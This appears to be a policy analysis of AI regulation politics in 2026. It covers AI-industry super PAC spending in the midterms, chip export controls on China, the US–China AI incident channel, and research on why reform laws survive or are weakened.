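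On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework in which Washington oversees national and international risks, while states keep their power to protect consumers, workers and children. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* calls this a bipartisan agreement. The governors' position protects state laws on hiring and chatbots better than it protects California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because catastrophic risks are among those the governors would leave to Washington.

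### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was the main opponent of Leading the Future. Its money also comes from the industry. By September its main group had raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, but it may also find them easier to follow than some of its competitors would.

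| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the candidates for Congress it backed | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit. A tracker cited by Stan counted only $79 million in AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, so the totals are uncertain.

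Leading the Future's 85% success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records for The Intercept. A summary of the analysis, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), reports that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

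Contested races are more informative, and they do not show that the money was decisive. Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June although his side spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat. In South Carolina, groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

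Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, but he then disappointed the group by supporting state AI regulation. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote major state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

The industry's campaigners found it more useful to talk about China than about AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Leading the Future, an industry campaign network, defended the growth of AI as critical to countering China. One of its first ads, for a Texas Republican, promoted American technology investment in the race to beat China without mentioning AI directly, presumably because the network's consultants thought voters would prefer that to a defence of AI companies.

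Donors can keep their influence even when candidates they back lose. NDTV Profit points out that stopping or weakening a federal law is easier than passing one, so even a few grateful legislators can be useful to them.

### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips because Chinese companies could use them to train AI models for military and other purposes. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, led a lobbying campaign, with the White House's support, that got the act removed from the annual defence bill. Weeks later the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

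A year later Nvidia was losing the argument. On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put three measures into the new defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months. (Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.)
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
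- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML.

None of these was law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Commerce Department had already issued a binding rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

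The department tightened control of the hardware used to make AI models, but the same rule formally repealed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already said it would not enforce. The repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the numbers that developers produce in training and that anyone needs to run the model.

Rivalry with China can't fully explain the change, because the rivalry was just as strong in 2025, when Nvidia won. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the three measures were already being considered for the defence bill by July. In November a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer suspected of smuggling chips to China damaged the company's standing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up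 in China, though he maintained that the company had obeyed the law. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that supporters of the controls won because their most effective opponent had discredited himself. Republican leaders also wanted to settle the terms before the Democrats took over in January.

Nvidia also appealed to competitiveness. Huang warned that shutting the company out of China would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. He may be right, but his opponents could also appeal to rivalry with China. The main change in 2026 was in which side Congress believed.

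One of the industry's practical objections also weakened. Nvidia and other companies had said that chip tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. In the week of the hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to install software that can report the chips' location.

### The US–China incident channel

In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still building the channel. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*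 (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the countries planned to share methods of testing new models before release.

The agreement places no duties on companies. But the US government can tell Beijing about an accident only if it knows of one, and no federal law requires American developers to report serious incidents to the government. If either government takes the channel seriously, it has a reason to require such reports at home.

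| Development in 2026 | Binding on companies by 4 December? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for national rules | No |
| Amodei's three steps | No |
| White House accord | No |
| US–China talks and incident channel | No |
| Commerce Department's chip rule | Yes |
| Three chip measures in the defence bill | Not yet |

### Which rules rivalry favours

Economic rivalry encourages governments to adopt rules that hurt a rival more than their own country. Chip controls are an example, though companies in friendly countries bear part of the cost. The Dutch company ASML, for example, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Rules that protect models against theft cost domestic developers money, but they keep valuable technology from competitors, so a government worried about the race has reason to support them.

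Rules that delay or forbid the release of domestic products are most at risk. A release ban immediately reduces a developer's sales, while much of the protection may go to people in other countries. Disclosure duties are less at risk because they cost developers less. Rivalry does little to protect a rule against biased hiring software, because the rule neither weakens a foreign army nor keeps a secret.

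Chip controls may give American developers more time to be careful, but they don't themselves make any American model safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leader's caution depends on enmity between the teams as well as on the size of its lead. Suppose every team can see the scores, the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The safety level is then 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If controls widen the lead to 0.6 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.75. If they widen the lead only to 0.45 and raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.45. Controls that anger China without slowing it much could therefore make the race more dangerous.

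### Why some laws last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, compares what happened to several American reforms after Congress passed them. The reforms were meant to serve the general public at the expense of well-organised groups. The 1986 tax reform cut rates and closed loopholes, but Congress later raised rates and created new loopholes. The 1996 farm law was supposed to phase out subsidies, but Congress started paying farmers extra again when crop prices fell two years later. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, survived. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines built new businesses around the open market.

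Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, by breaking up the institutions that could reverse it and giving people a reason to invest in the new arrangement. He relies on case studies, so he can't show how much each factor matters, and he chose cases whose outcomes were already known.

The argument applies well to AI safety laws, which also protect a large public by placing burdens on a few powerful companies. The EU's high-risk rules were easy to postpone partly because few businesses yet depended on them. Illinois's audit requirement may be harder to remove once auditing firms have hired staff and developers have built the audits into their routines. The auditors would defend the law out of self-interest, even if the audits turned out to be useless.

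Two statistical studies used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that something still intact will end in the next period. Small yearly risks add up: a law with a hypothetical 10% chance of being weakened each year has a 59% chance of staying intact for five years, compared with 77% if the hypothetical yearly chance is 5%.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied when Congress amended major postwar laws. They found that political conditions both when a law passed and afterward affected how long it went without major amendment. Any federal AI law of 2027 or 2028 will need a bargain between a Democratic Congress and Trump, unless Congress overrides his veto. That bargain could include compromises that both parties would like to reopen. But amendments can also strengthen a law. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed some rules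 and added two bans, so counting amendments doesn't measure how often laws get weaker.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked spending on federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 in *After Enactment* (2010). The more the party balance in Congress had shifted since a programme began, the more likely Congress was to end it or cut its budget. This finding applies best to the parts of AI regulation that need public money, such as an office of inspectors. A duty on companies to publish safety plans has no budget for Congress to cut. The finding may also apply poorly to the EU, where changing coalitions pass most laws.

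The finding is mildly reassuring for state laws in California and New York, where one party has controlled the government for years, but less so for a federal law that depends on the majority elected in 2026.

### Design features that could help

Legislators can set a fixed starting date for a law or wait until technical standards are ready. A fixed date, which the EU chose, lets companies plan and removes the incentive to slow the standards down. But if the standards are late, companies have a good argument for another delay. Legislators could also set a fixed date and have simpler government specifications apply if the standards aren't ready, though officials would then have to write specifications that nobody may ever use.

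Thresholds that exempt small companies remove many of a law's potential opponents, including the most sympathetic ones. This helped SB 53 but was not possible for Colorado's broad act. However, a small developer may build something dangerous, especially as training becomes cheaper. A regulator could respond by lowering the thresholds, but it might then also have the power to raise them under pressure.

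Governments could prepare by funding standards and authorities before a law's duties begin, which would have removed the EU's strongest reason for delay. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, told the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures. That is reasonable, but opponents could also use endless preparation to keep a law from starting. New York will fund the office that supervises large developers by charging those developers, which makes the office less dependent on each year's budget but more dependent on the companies it regulates. Auditors are similarly dependent when developers choose and pay them, and Utah legislators are considering how to prevent that.

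If a federal AI law sets a floor, meaning a minimum standard that states can exceed, state laws remain in force as a backup. If Congress repealed the federal law in 2030, for example, California's would still apply. Under a federal ceiling, states would have stopped enforcing their own rules and might need years to rebuild them. However, a floor gives companies less uniformity, which makes them harder to win over, and a bill without their support may never get 60 votes in the Senate.

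**International agreement.** Duties that bind both the United States and China would deal with rivalry most directly, because neither country's firms would gain from the other's restraint. Britain's delays to its banking rules show that an agreement is not enough when a country doubts that others will apply it. Checking compliance is also difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles.

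Because chips are easier to count than models, the tracking that Congress wants in order to keep chips away from China could one day help the American and Chinese governments verify each other's use of computing power. But China would first have to trust the tracking, and it is unlikely to trust software that an American company designed for American audits.
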